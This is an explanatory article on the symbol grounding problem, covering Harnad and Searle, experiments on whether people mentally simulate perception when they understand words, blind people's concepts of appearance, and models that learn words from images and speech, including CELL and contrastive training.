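# Perceptual symbol grounding and learning language from images and sound in artificial systems

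## The symbol grounding problem

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who interpret it. It comes from cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, and it applies to any machine that handles words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem and gave its best-known illustration. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined having to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more strings. Harnad called this a merry-go-round, because the learner never arrives at what anything means.

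A three-entry dictionary illustrates the symbol grounding problem. It defines a brook as a small stream, a stream as a small river, and a river as a very large brook. An English speaker who has seen running water understands these definitions easily. With nonsense words in place of the nouns, a *zib* is a small *dax*, a *dax* is a small *wug*, and a *wug* is a very large *zib*. A learner who already knows the word "small" can work out that a zib is smaller than a wug, but not that the entries concern water, because pebble, stone and boulder fit the definitions just as well. A fourth entry stating that a wug flows would rule out the rocks, but only for a learner who already knew what flowing is, and anyone else would have to look up "flows" too.

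Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-only dictionary would be very hard but perhaps possible, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something close to it. He argued that they succeed because they already have a first language and experience of the world to work from. He thought that learning Chinese this way as a *first* language was impossible, and added in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary. Much of the current debate about language models is about whether the claim in that footnote is right.

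The dictionary learner has no way to get from words to their referents. A referent is the thing, event or property in the world that a word stands for, which is not quite the same as the word's meaning. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 2003), an encyclopedia entry that shares its title with the earlier paper, gives the example of "Tony Blair", "the UK's current prime minister" and "Cheri Blair's husband". In 2003 all three referred to the same man, but they differ in meaning because they pick him out in different ways.

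### The Chinese room

In the narrow sense used in this argument, a symbol is a token with an arbitrary shape, such as a numeral or a written word, that belongs to a system of such tokens. Explicit rules govern how the tokens combine, based only on their shapes. People can nevertheless interpret the whole system as being about something. For example, the numeral "2" looks nothing like a pair of things, and a pocket calculator manipulates it according to its shape, yet the results are true of quantities. Harnad says the meaning is in our heads, not in the calculator.

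The philosopher John Searle had already based a famous argument on this gap in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). His target was the story-understanding programs of Roger Schank's group at Yale. In one sample story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story never mentions it. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

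Searle replied by imagining himself doing the program's job by hand. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. Following the rules, he identifies the characters that come in by their shapes and passes out other characters in response. If the rules are good enough, people outside cannot distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he has no idea that the story is about hamburgers. He knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". Searle argued that the computer understands nothing either, since he is doing everything it does. Some critics answered that the whole room understands Chinese and that Searle is only a part of it. He responded that he could memorise the rulebook, do the work in his head, and still not know a word of Chinese.

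Harnad drew from this a distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic meaning. The words in a book have extrinsic meaning, which Harnad called "parasitic" because it depends on what is in readers' heads. The words in a reader's own head have intrinsic meaning, because they mean something without anyone else interpreting them. The symbol grounding problem is the question of whether a word inside a computer is more like the word on the page or the word in the head, and what would give it intrinsic meaning if it has none.

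Harnad adopted only part of Searle's position. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Searle was concerned with understanding, which he left unexplained, whereas Harnad asked how internal symbols could have meaning whether or not the system understands anything. Searle also thought that no program could be sufficient for understanding, while Harnad thought the grounding problem could be solved. Harnad granted that someone building useful machines may ignore the problem if ungrounded symbols work, since the symbols then don't need to mean anything to the machine.

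Searle considered the reply that a computer would understand if it were put inside a robot with a television camera for eyes and motors for limbs. He answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man would go on matching shapes to shapes, without knowing that some of them came from a camera. If Searle is right, adding pictures or sound to a language system does not give it understanding.

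### Harnad's three kinds of representation

Harnad's own solution starts from two human abilities. People can *discriminate* between horses, which means telling two of them apart and judging how alike they are. They can also *identify* a horse, which means seeing it and calling it a horse, not a mule or a donkey. Harnad argued that each ability needs its own kind of internal representation.

He proposed **iconic representations** for discrimination. An icon is an internal copy of the pattern that an object projects onto the sense organs, such as the shapes a horse projects onto the retina. The copy preserves the form of the original, so laying one icon over another gives a measure of how much two things differ. Icons are not enough for identification because there are endlessly many of them and they blend into one another, with no clear boundary between those of horses and those of mules.

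Identification therefore needs **categorical representations**, which are icons reduced to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things they might be confused with. Evolution may have supplied a few, but most, including the one for horses, must come from experience. A name can then be attached to the category, but Harnad did not consider the name meaningful at this stage. An icon of a horse doesn't mean "horse" any more than a camera image does, and a set of names that are only triggered by the right objects is what he called "an inert taxonomy".

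Meaning comes in with **symbolic representations**, which are strings of names that describe category membership. Suppose a person has learned from experience to identify horses, and has separately learned to identify stripes. Then this string defines a new word:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

The definition of "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes" inherits its grounding from those two words. Because both are connected to perceptual categories, someone who had never seen a zebra could use the definition to recognise one at first sight. Harnad held that some words must connect directly to perception and that definitions can ground the rest. He did not claim that "horse" must be one of the directly grounded words, and he left open how many there must be. A footnote concedes that the scheme also needs logical words such as "not" and "all". He offered no sensory grounding for these, which is a significant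 omission in a theory of language.

Harnad's scheme needs a way to find the features that distinguish horses from other things. He gave this task to connectionist networks, the ancestors of today's neural networks, which would take icons as input, produce names, and be adjusted when the names were wrong. Critics could object that there was nothing for a network to find, since Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of the word "game" had persuaded many people that the members of an ordinary category share no common feature. Harnad answered that nobody had yet looked properly, and that pattern-learning methods were too new to judge. Networks can now caption photographs, which supports his proposal as far as recognition goes, but doesn't show that they use one fixed set of features per category.

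The scheme also resembles the robot reply, so it needs an answer to Searle. Harnad answers that picking out a referent takes physical processes that connect a system to its surroundings, such as those in a retina, and that a man cannot carry these out by following rules. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou later went further and proposed that stored fragments of perception can themselves serve as symbols. Harnad holds that grounding is necessary for meaning but may not be enough. In the 2003 entry he allows that a machine could pick out every referent as well as a person does and still have no conscious experience, so that nothing would mean anything to it.

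### Embeddings, encoders and text-only models

A neural network passes numbers through many layers of simple units, which use arithmetic to turn them into other numbers. Each connection between units has a strength. Without a programmer writing a rule for a concept such as "horse", training changes these strengths little by little so that the output comes closer to the desired one.

Inside a network, a word, an image or a stretch of sound takes the form of an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, introduce the idea with simple counts. Take a word, look at the four words on either side of it wherever it occurs, and count the neighbours. For the text of Wikipedia, part of the result looks like this:

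| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a crude embedding. The usual way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out their lengths, so a common word and a rare one can still match. With counts like these, the value is 0 for words that share no neighbours and rises to 1 for words whose neighbours occur in the same proportions. On the five columns above, "cherry" and "strawberry" score 0.97, while "cherry" and "digital" score 0.02. The calculation thus recovers the resemblance between cherries and strawberries from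 text alone. Modern networks learn their embeddings during training instead of counting, and the individual numbers are seldom as easy to interpret as "times near *pie*", but similar words still end up close together.

An encoder is the part of a network that turns raw input into an embedding. An image encoder takes in the brightness and colour values of pixels, and a speech encoder takes in a waveform. If two encoders produce embeddings of the same length, training can bring the embeddings of a picture and its description close together in a shared space, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain for models that learn from images and captions. Many current systems instead learn a mapping between an existing image encoder and an existing language model, as *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) describes.

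A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. In Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, an example model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". During training, the model's prediction is compared with the word that actually came next, and its connection strengths are adjusted to make that word more probable. A text-only model does this without images or sound. Predicting well takes knowledge. For example, a model that can finish "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" with "flowers" has learned that these are flowers.

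Such a model is about as close as anyone has come to Harnad's learner with all of Chinese literature but no experience of China. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that its embeddings, unlike the symbols in the systems Harnad had in mind, are not arbitrary, because patterns of language use have formed them. They argue that the grounding problem remains, since a list of numbers that reflects how people use "horse" still has no evident connection to horses. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes language as a shared codebook. Text contains the entries and the relations among them, so a model can recover which words are alike and how they combine. The senses supply what the entries stand for, and a model without senses has to infer it from neighbouring entries.

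### Three things "meaning" could be

The obvious remedy is to give the system sensory input. A network can learn that a certain stretch of sound tends to accompany pictures of horses, and can learn similar associations for thousands of words. Whether these associations can supply the meanings that language needs depends on which of three abilities or relations one has in mind, and a system might have any of them without the others.

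One part of knowing a word is knowing what it refers to, which lets someone name a horse on sight or find the spoons in a drawer. Another is using the word well in sentences, which requires knowing that a horse is an animal, that it cannot also be a cow, and what follows from someone's having sold one. The philosopher Diego Marconi called these abilities referential and inferential competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) illustrates the difference with a zoologist who may know far more facts about manatees than a layman who has lived among them all his life, though the layman is better at recognising one. Brain damage can separate the two abilities, leaving some patients who reason normally with words they can no longer apply to objects, and others with the reverse loss. So when a network matches the sound "manatee" to the right photograph, this is evidence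 of referential competence but hardly any evidence of inferential competence. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), which studies what visual definitions can teach a small language model, makes a similarly limited prediction that pictures should help with what words denote and what their referents are like.

The remaining sense, **reference as philosophers use the term**, is the hardest to test. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that what a speaker can recognise or describe does not determine what the speaker's words refer to. Someone whose beliefs about Aristotle are mostly false still refers to him by the name "Aristotle", because a chain of speakers leads back to the people who first used it. A person who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because others in the community can tell them apart. Putnam also imagined a planet where the rivers hold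 a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. A detector trained on the look of water would respond to both liquids, but on Putnam's view our word "water" refers only to ours. Harnad acknowledged the difficulty, noting that people might have first given the name "gold" to fool's gold, and it would still have been the right word for what they were trying to pick out. If reference depends on history and community, learning to recognise things may not secure it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

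## Experiments on whether people re-enact perception to understand words

Barsalou's proposal that stored fragments of perception serve as symbols, which words call up, makes a testable claim about people. If understanding a word involves a simulation, meaning a partial re-enactment of perception when the thing itself is absent, then reading about an object should call up how it would look, sound or feel, including details that the sentence leaves out. Barsalou gave the example of a pencil, which stands upright in a cup and lies flat in a drawer, though neither "the pencil is in the cup" nor "the pencil is in the drawer" mentions its orientation. An amodal representation, one in a separate code with no resemblance to perception, might record only IN(PENCIL, CUP) and omit the orientation.

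### Matching sentences with pictures

*Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension* (Zwaan and Pecher, 2012) recounts how Rob Stanfield, a graduate student of the psychologist Rolf Zwaan, devised an experiment in which participants read a sentence, see a picture, and decide whether the pictured object was in the sentence. If the sentence mentions a pencil, the answer is yes whichever way the pictured pencil points, so its orientation doesn't matter to the task. The 40 participants in Stanfield and Zwaan's 2001 study still answered 44 milliseconds faster when the orientation matched the one the sentence implied. In 2002 Zwaan's group did the same with shape. People read "The eagle was in the sky" or "The eagle was in the nest" and then saw an eagle with its wings outstretched or folded. The 42 participants were 64 milliseconds faster when the shape matched.

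Colour gave the opposite result. The psychologist Louise Connell had people read sentences such as "John looked at the steak in the butcher's window" and found that they responded faster to a picture of a brown steak than to one of a red steak. Connell also took this as support for simulation, arguing that colour is a less stable property of objects than shape. This is a problem for testing the theory, because a result in either direction would then count in its favour.

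Zwaan and Pecher reran each of the three experiments twice online, using the same materials and recruiting 200 people per run. The table gives the average advantage for matching pictures, with the number of people analysed in brackets. A minus sign means people were faster when the picture did *not* match.

| Implied property | Original studies | Repeats by Zwaan and Pecher |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 44 ms (40) | 33 ms (164), 38 ms (172) |
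| Shape | 64 ms (42) | 57 ms (176), 70 ms (176) |
| Colour | −138 ms (60), −154 ms (42) | 157 ms (152), 85 ms (152) |

The reversal for colour disappeared, and people responded faster to matching pictures in all six runs, but the effects were small. For orientation, the gap between matching and mismatching pictures was about a tenth of the standard deviation in response times. Neither orientation run alone provided much evidence for an effect over no effect, although the two combined did.

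The orientation effect, which started this line of work with the pencil example, now has little support. *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025) tested nearly 4,000 people and found no compelling evidence that they respond faster to a matching orientation. It was a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed the plan before seeing any results.

The effects of shape and colour have held up better. Zwaan and Pecher list several other studies that found the shape effect. For colour, *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers* (van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) removed a flaw in the earlier designs. In those experiments, pictures that matched the sentence were more likely to need the answer yes, so participants could have used the match as a hint. The new experiments added pictures that matched in colour but needed the answer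 no. People were still faster and more accurate when the colours matched, both in their native language and in a second one.

Zwaan and Pecher cite two experiments as evidence against the idea that people visualise only because a picture follows every sentence, and wouldn't do so when reading a novel. In one, people recognised matching pictures more accurately 45 minutes after reading the sentences. In the other, people saw the pictures first, as part of what seemed to be an unrelated study. Twenty minutes later, their eyes rested longer on sentences that implied a different orientation from the one pictured.

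It is less clear what people are simulating. Someone who associates the word "nest" with perched birds would recognise a picture of a perched eagle faster without picturing the scene that the whole sentence describes. *Sentence-based mental simulations* accepts that single words trigger simulations but calls clear evidence that whole sentences do so "still sparse". It uses test sentences whose words suggest different pictures. In "The egg was in the fridge as Mary ate", "fridge" suggests an egg in its shell and "ate" suggests a peeled one, so associations with single words shouldn't favour either picture.

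Simulation in this sense need not be conscious. People with aphantasia report no visual imagery. Speed, Mak and McRae (2026), in *Investigating mental simulation during sentence comprehension in aphantasia*, gave them sentences such as "Melissa's dog was hard to find in the mud", followed by a picture of a dog in a matching or mismatching colour. They showed a match effect, as did the comparison group. Neither group showed a match effect for whether the sentence implied that the object was near or far away, which was another failure to repeat an earlier finding. So far, the match effect seems to occur for some visual properties and not for others.

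### Switching between the senses

A different kind of experiment uses no pictures. People monitoring for lights, tones and touches at the same time respond more slowly to a tone that follows a light than to one that follows another tone, because moving attention between senses takes time. Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou (2003), in *Verifying Different Modality Properties for Concepts Produces Switching Costs*, reasoned that if concepts consist of stored perception, thinking about a sound after thinking about a taste should cause the same delay.

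Sixty-four students saw pairs of words, such as "blender" and "loud", and judged whether the property was usually true of the thing. Just before this pair, some students had judged whether leaves can be rustling, which also involves sound, and others whether cranberries can be tart, which involves taste. Filler questions hid the pattern. Students answered more slowly when the sense changed, by 29 milliseconds when both words appeared together and by 20 milliseconds when the name of the thing appeared first.

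An amodal theory could explain this if "rustling" simply brings "loud" to mind. The second experiment, with 88 students, tested that possibility using properties people strongly associate with each other, such as "spotless" and "clean". If association were responsible, these pairs should have made responses much faster. Response times differed by only 1 millisecond, while changing sense slowed responses by 41 milliseconds.

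Later experiments have found the switching effect again, more clearly in French than in German. The control for association is good, but it only deals with one word prompting another. People may also use "rustling" and "loud" alongside similar words, as they do "cherry" and "strawberry" in the table of word counts from Wikipedia. A reader who has learned this similarity from language might move more easily between sound words without re-enacting any sound. So the experiment shows that the senses help to organise people's knowledge of properties, but it is weaker evidence about the format in which they store that knowledge.

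### The action-sentence compatibility effect

The best-known failure concerns movement. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. "Art handed you the pen" describes a movement towards the listener, and "You handed the pen to Art" describes one away. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, responses were 155 milliseconds (about 9%) faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described. Researchers called this the action-sentence compatibility effect and often cited it as evidence that people use their motor system to understand sentences.

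Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. The team included Glenberg and Zwaan, both proponents of the theory. Participants held down a button while a sentence played through headphones. If the sentence made sense, they let go and pressed a nearer or farther button, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The team decided in advance that an effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter and that one above 100 milliseconds would agree with the earlier literature.

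The analysis covered 1,278 people. Among native English speakers, the average time to let go after a "towards" sentence was 1,928 milliseconds when the directions matched and 1,929 when they didn't. After an "away" sentence, the averages were 1,942 and 1,941. None of the 18 laboratories found a statistically significant effect.

The consensus paper *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* replies that in almost every laboratory the individual scores form two clusters, one above zero and one below. An average of zero could then hide a real effect that speeds some people up and slows others down. This is possible, but nobody predicted it, and there is a more mundane explanation. Each participant heard only one version of each sentence, paired with one direction of response, so differences between the sentences could push individual scores either way. Morey and colleagues suspected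 that such differences partly explain why the effect is unreliable.

The other reply comes from a 2022 meta-analysis by Winter and colleagues, which pooled the results of many experiments. Hambric, Sides and colleagues (2026) report that it found a small but significant effect, which varied with the choice of sentences and the delay before the response. But a meta-analysis can include only the experiments that researchers find, and Morey and colleagues note that several members of their team knew of unpublished failures. A large experiment with a plan fixed in advance doesn't have this problem. The standard version of the effect should no longer count as evidence for simulation, though not every version has been disproved.

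### Does the activity do any work?

Brain imaging gives the theory more direct support. When people recall that roses are red after seeing only the name or a grey picture, activity rises in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain towards the back that is also active when they see colours. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system* reviews these findings together with classic cases of patients who lost their knowledge of object colours. These patients had damage to the same region, but it extended into neighbouring areas, so it is hard to be sure which part of the damage caused the loss.

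In 2008 the cognitive neuroscientists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued that activation of this kind does not show that understanding a word depends on it. Suppose a person understands "kick" through an amodal concept, and activity then spreads to the parts of the brain that control the leg. A scanner would show motor activity every time, even though that activity was a result of understanding the word and not part of understanding it. Similarly, the word "lemon" may make someone's mouth water, but nobody thinks this is how people know what lemons are.

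The same objection applies to the eagle experiment. If readers first understand the sentence in an amodal code and picture spread wings a moment later, they will still recognise the matching picture faster. Reaction times can show that perceptual detail becomes available, but not that understanding depended on it. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three possibilities: simulation might be necessary for knowledge, useful but not necessary, or neither.

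To choose between these, researchers have to interfere with the sensory or motor system and see whether understanding suffers. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition*, Barsalou (2020) replies to critics that studies of people with brain damage and experiments that stimulate the brain increasingly show a causal role for simulation. He leaves open whether amodal symbols accompany simulations, and whether representations drawn from language also play a central part. He also raises the possibility that the brain's association areas, which combine information from several senses, hold knowledge that people can use without any sensory activity. That would be close to what Mahon and Caramazza proposed.

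Barsalou concedes that the action-sentence effect failed to replicate, but names other effects that have replicated. In one, reading "bird" makes people slower to identify an unrelated letter at the top of a screen, supposedly because they are already simulating a bird there. He argues that mental processes take different forms in different situations, so an effect found in one experiment may not appear in the next, even when both are well run. For example, the concept of pizza might bring to mind its taste on one occasion and its look on another.

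This reply is plausible about pizza, but it is a weak defence of a failed experiment unless somebody can specify beforehand which situations produce the effect. The 18 laboratories all used the same procedure, which may have been unfavourable, but the team had adapted it from a version that had produced the effect before. The reply also does little to defend the orientation effect, which did not appear convincingly across 18 languages.

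### What blind people know about appearance

Another way to test whether understanding visual words requires visual simulation is to study people blind from birth, who have no sights to re-enact. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of causal tests, reports that blind people acquire knowledge strongly resembling that of sighted people, including knowledge of things people usually learn about by sight. This counts against the idea that visual simulation is necessary, which predicts that visual words should mean little to people blind from birth.

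Blind and sighted people's concepts resemble each other only up to a point. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and a colleague asked blind and sighted adults to sort animals by size, height, shape, colour and texture. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study the paper describes, all but a few blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when asked to sort the foods into groups. They seem to have given their knowledge of colour less weight.

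According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, blind and sighted people agree most about the colours of natural kinds, such as bananas, and of manufactured things whose colour has a function, such as stop signs. They agree less about manufactured things whose colour serves no purpose, such as mugs. One explanation is that blind people reason about colour in addition to memorising what they hear. Someone who knows what a stop sign is for can work out that all stop signs should be the same conspicuous colour, but can't work out a particular mug's colour from knowing what mugs are for.

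Touch gives blind people some of the knowledge that others get from sight. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals* asked people to convey words through silent gestures and to list the features of things. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but just as often for objects that people do handle. Both groups might mime peeling a banana, but sighted people were more likely to also trace its outline. The groups differed most on animals, for which blind people also listed fewer perceptual features. This is what one would expect if blind people learn about objects like bananas by handling them, and about animals like rhinos mostly from other people.

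### Two stores of colour knowledge

Brain imaging suggests that sighted people store knowledge of colour in two forms, one sensory and one derived from language, and that people blind from birth have only the second. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues compared the two groups while they thought about the colours of fruits and vegetables. In sighted people but not in blind people, activity in the colour-sensitive part of the visual cortex reflected which items have similar colours. Activity in a region of the left anterior temporal lobe, near the front of the brain's language system, reflected colour similarity in both groups.

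In later work, *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* concludes that even the sensory store depends on a connection with the language system. But *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain despite the absence of a developed language system* finds that monkeys' brains also represent the typical colours of familiar objects, so language can't be a general requirement for remembering object colours. Language may take over part of organising this memory in humans, which would make the two stores less separate than the 2020 study suggested.

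### What a machine would need

The evidence from blind people counts strongly against the idea that a system must have seen colours to learn facts about them or to use colour words sensibly in conversation. Language conveys much of this knowledge, but unevenly. People often mention that bananas are yellow but have little reason to mention that bears are bigger than cows. A machine without vision should therefore do well on the aspects of appearance that people talk about and worse on visual details too obvious to mention.

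Studies of people blind from birth don't show that language is enough without any senses, because these people still hear, touch and move, and they learn a first language from people who share their surroundings. Harnad's hypothetical learner, who has a Chinese dictionary and no experience of anything, is in a much worse position, which no study of people can reproduce. Perception could still be necessary for word meaning even though no particular sense is.

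Learning a concept through perception is also different from re-enacting perception each time one uses it. Barsalou's theory includes both, but most of the experiments above concern re-enactment, for which the evidence is mixed. A machine might learn the word "eagle" from thousands of photographs and then represent it in a form that doesn't resemble a photograph. The human evidence gives no reason to rule this out. It supports treating perception as one of several sources of word knowledge, most useful for the details that people leave unsaid.

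## Learning to match images with spoken descriptions

A machine that learns words through perception has to link words to kinds of things, starting from raw sound and pixels. This is hard because speech has no gaps between words, and most of what people say doesn't name anything in view. The first serious attempt to learn spoken words from a microphone and a camera was CELL (Cross-channel Early Lexical Learning), which Deb Roy and Alex Pentland built at the MIT Media Laboratory. Since about 2015, researchers have mostly trained pairs of neural networks on large collections of photographs with spoken captions.

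### CELL

Roy and Pentland (2002), in *Learning words from sights and sounds*, recorded six caregivers playing with infants aged eight to eleven months. The toys were balls, shoes, keys, dogs, horses, cars and trucks. Nobody asked the caregivers to teach words, and only about one word in 13 referred to an object. For example, one caregiver playing with a toy dog said, "He's gonna hide behind my shoe".

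CELL first turns speech into estimates of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the first sounds of "pat" and "bat". A small neural network estimates the probability of each of 40 phonemes 100 times a second, and is right slightly less than 60% of the time. CELL treats any stretch of sound between any two estimated phoneme boundaries as a candidate word if it contains a vowel. It learned words without transcripts, but its phoneme network had been trained on recordings that people had transcribed by hand. Roy (2002), in *Grounded Spoken Language Acquisition*, defended this prior training on the grounds that six-month-olds can already tell the sounds of their language apart.

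For each toy, CELL has 15 camera views. In each view, it takes every pair of points on the toy's outline, measures the distance between them and the angle between the edges at those points, and counts how often each combination occurs. These counts stay the same when the toy moves, rotates in the picture or appears larger. Roy's version also records colour, but the experiment with caregivers used only shape, so CELL could not have learned "red" from that experiment.

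CELL then uses two filters to find words. The **recurrence filter** holds the last five utterances, each paired with the toy in play at the time. If two of them contain similar stretches of sound and are paired with similar shapes, CELL copies the sound and shape into long-term memory as a possible word. This works because caregivers repeat themselves, often saying "ball" several times in half a minute. But they also repeat "the", so the filter may pair "the" with a ball.

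The **mutual information filter** removes such mistakes by comparing many occasions. This is a form of cross-situational learning, which means working out what a word refers to by tracking what is present each time one hears it. CELL takes one stored pair, such as the sound "dog" with a dog's shape, and compares it with all the others in memory. For each of them, *A* is 1 if the sound matches and 0 if not, and *V* is 1 if the shape matches and 0 if not. CELL then calculates

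mutual information = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂ ( *p*ᵢⱼ / (*a*ᵢ *v*ⱼ) )

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of stored pairs for which *A* equals *i* and *V* equals *j*, *a*ᵢ is the share for which *A* equals *i*, and *v*ⱼ is the share for which *V* equals *j*. The sum runs over the four combinations of 0 and 1. The result measures how much knowing whether the sound matches helps predict whether the shape matches. Suppose memory holds 100 pairs, of which 20 match "dog" in sound, 20 match the dog in shape, and 18 match in both. The mutual information is then about 0.49 bits. If "yeah" also had 20 matches in sound but only 4 of those matched the dog in shape, as expected by chance, the mutual information would be zero. CELL tries different limits on how close a match must be, uses those that give the highest value, and keeps the pair if this value passes a threshold.

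Roy and Pentland compared the 15 best entries for each caregiver with those from a sound-only version, which looked for recurring sounds without using the images. On average, 72% of CELL's entries were single English words, allowing for an attached "the" or a wrong consonant at either end, against 31% for the sound-only version. CELL also paired 57% of its entries with the right kind of object, against 13%. It found exact word boundaries for only 28% of entries, against 7%. The images therefore helped CELL find words as well as learn what they referred to.

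CELL received each utterance with a single toy against a plain background, so unlike an infant, it never had to work out which of several objects the caregiver meant. The scoring was generous, so "fire" counted as a correct label for a toy fire truck. Roy also put CELL in a robot, which could look towards the right toy when it heard "brown dog". But CELL learned only a handful of words per speaker, using methods that people had designed for one kind of scene.

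### Two encoders and a shared space

Work on the problem largely stopped for ten years after about 2005. *Visually grounded models of spoken language*, a survey of the field, suggests that this was partly because datasets were small and private, and systems relied on many hand-built parts. When research resumed, neural networks replaced most of these parts. A visually grounded speech model is a network trained to match images with spoken descriptions, usually without text. In *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, Räsänen (2026) traces the basic modern design to a 2016 model by David Harwath and colleagues. This design has an image encoder, a speech encoder and a way to compare their outputs.

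Speech encoders often start from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. In a typical example, the first layer combines 40 frequency bands at each moment. Later layers combine longer and longer stretches of time, and the last one averages over the whole caption to give a single embedding of 1,024 numbers. The image encoder turns the pixels into an embedding of the same length, and the model scores how well the two match using their cosine or a similar measure. Some models instead compare each moment of speech with each patch of the image before combining the scores, which also lets them locate the named object.

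This network receives whole images with whole captions, and it can learn about words only by learning to give matching images and captions similar representations. Unlike CELL, it has no built-in phonemes, list of candidate words or separate memory for possible meanings.

### The contrastive loss

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the desired one. In contrastive learning, the loss is low when matching pairs have similar embeddings and mismatched pairs have dissimilar ones. For one spoken caption and *N* images, let *s*₁ be the caption's similarity to the matching image and *s*₂ to *s*ₙ its similarities to the others. The loss is

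L = −log [ exp(*s*₁/τ) / ( exp(*s*₁/τ) + exp(*s*₂/τ) + … + exp(*s*ₙ/τ) ) ]

The fraction is the matching image's share of the total and can be read as the probability that the model picks that image. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the shares.

Suppose the caption is "a brown horse in a field", and its similarities to three images are 0.8 for the matching photograph, 0.3 for a cow and 0.1 for a kitchen. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these similarities are 2.226, 1.350 and 1.105, which sum to 4.681. The matching photograph's share is 2.226/4.681, or 0.475, and the loss is −log 0.475, or about 0.74. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.1 instead gives 8, 3 and 1, whose exponentials are about 2,981, 20.1 and 2.7. The matching photograph's share rises to 0.992, and the loss falls to about 0.008.

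The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each similarity increases. For a mismatched image, this rate is the image's share divided by τ, and for the matching image, it is (share − 1)/τ.

| Image | Similarity | Share, τ = 1 | Gradient, τ = 1 | Share, τ = 0.1 | Gradient, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (match) | 0.8 | 0.475 | −0.525 | 0.992 | −0.076 |
| Cow | 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.007 | 0.067 |
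| Kitchen | 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Training moves each similarity against its gradient, which raises the caption's similarity to the horse image and lowers its similarity to the cow and kitchen images. At a temperature of 1, training pushes the cow and the kitchen away about equally hard. At 0.1, it pushes the cow away about seven times as hard as the kitchen, which concentrates learning on the images the model is most likely to confuse with the right one. Many models learn the temperature during training along with their other parameters.

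These changes pass back through both encoders. If the speech encoder gave "horse" and "cow" captions the same embedding, the model could not match each caption to its photograph, so training strengthens the encoder's response to the differences in sound. The speaker's voice helps little in choosing a photograph, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to preserve it. This is close to what Harnad wanted from categorical representations, with the mismatched images as the alternatives that the model might confuse with the right one.

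Mismatched pairs also prevent collapse, in which both encoders produce the same embedding for every input. If training only made matching pairs more similar, the encoders could collapse and give every match a perfect similarity of 1 without learning anything. With the contrastive loss, collapse gives each of the three images in the example a share of one third and a loss of log 3, or about 1.10, which is worse than the earlier 0.74.

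Training takes a batch of matched pairs and treats every other combination of image and caption in the batch as a mismatch, so nobody has to prepare mismatches by hand. *Separating the "Chirp" from the "Chat"* (Hamilton, Zisserman and colleagues, 2024) used batches of 80 pairs, so each batch also gives 6,320 mismatches. The loss usually covers matching in both directions, from captions to images and from images to captions.

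Some of these mismatches are false, since a caption about a beach may fit several beach photographs in the same batch. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Speech-based Person Retrieval*, where they trained a model to find photographs of a person from a spoken description. They counted all photographs of the same person as matches. They could do this because their dataset recorded who was in each photograph, but ordinary captions come with no such record.

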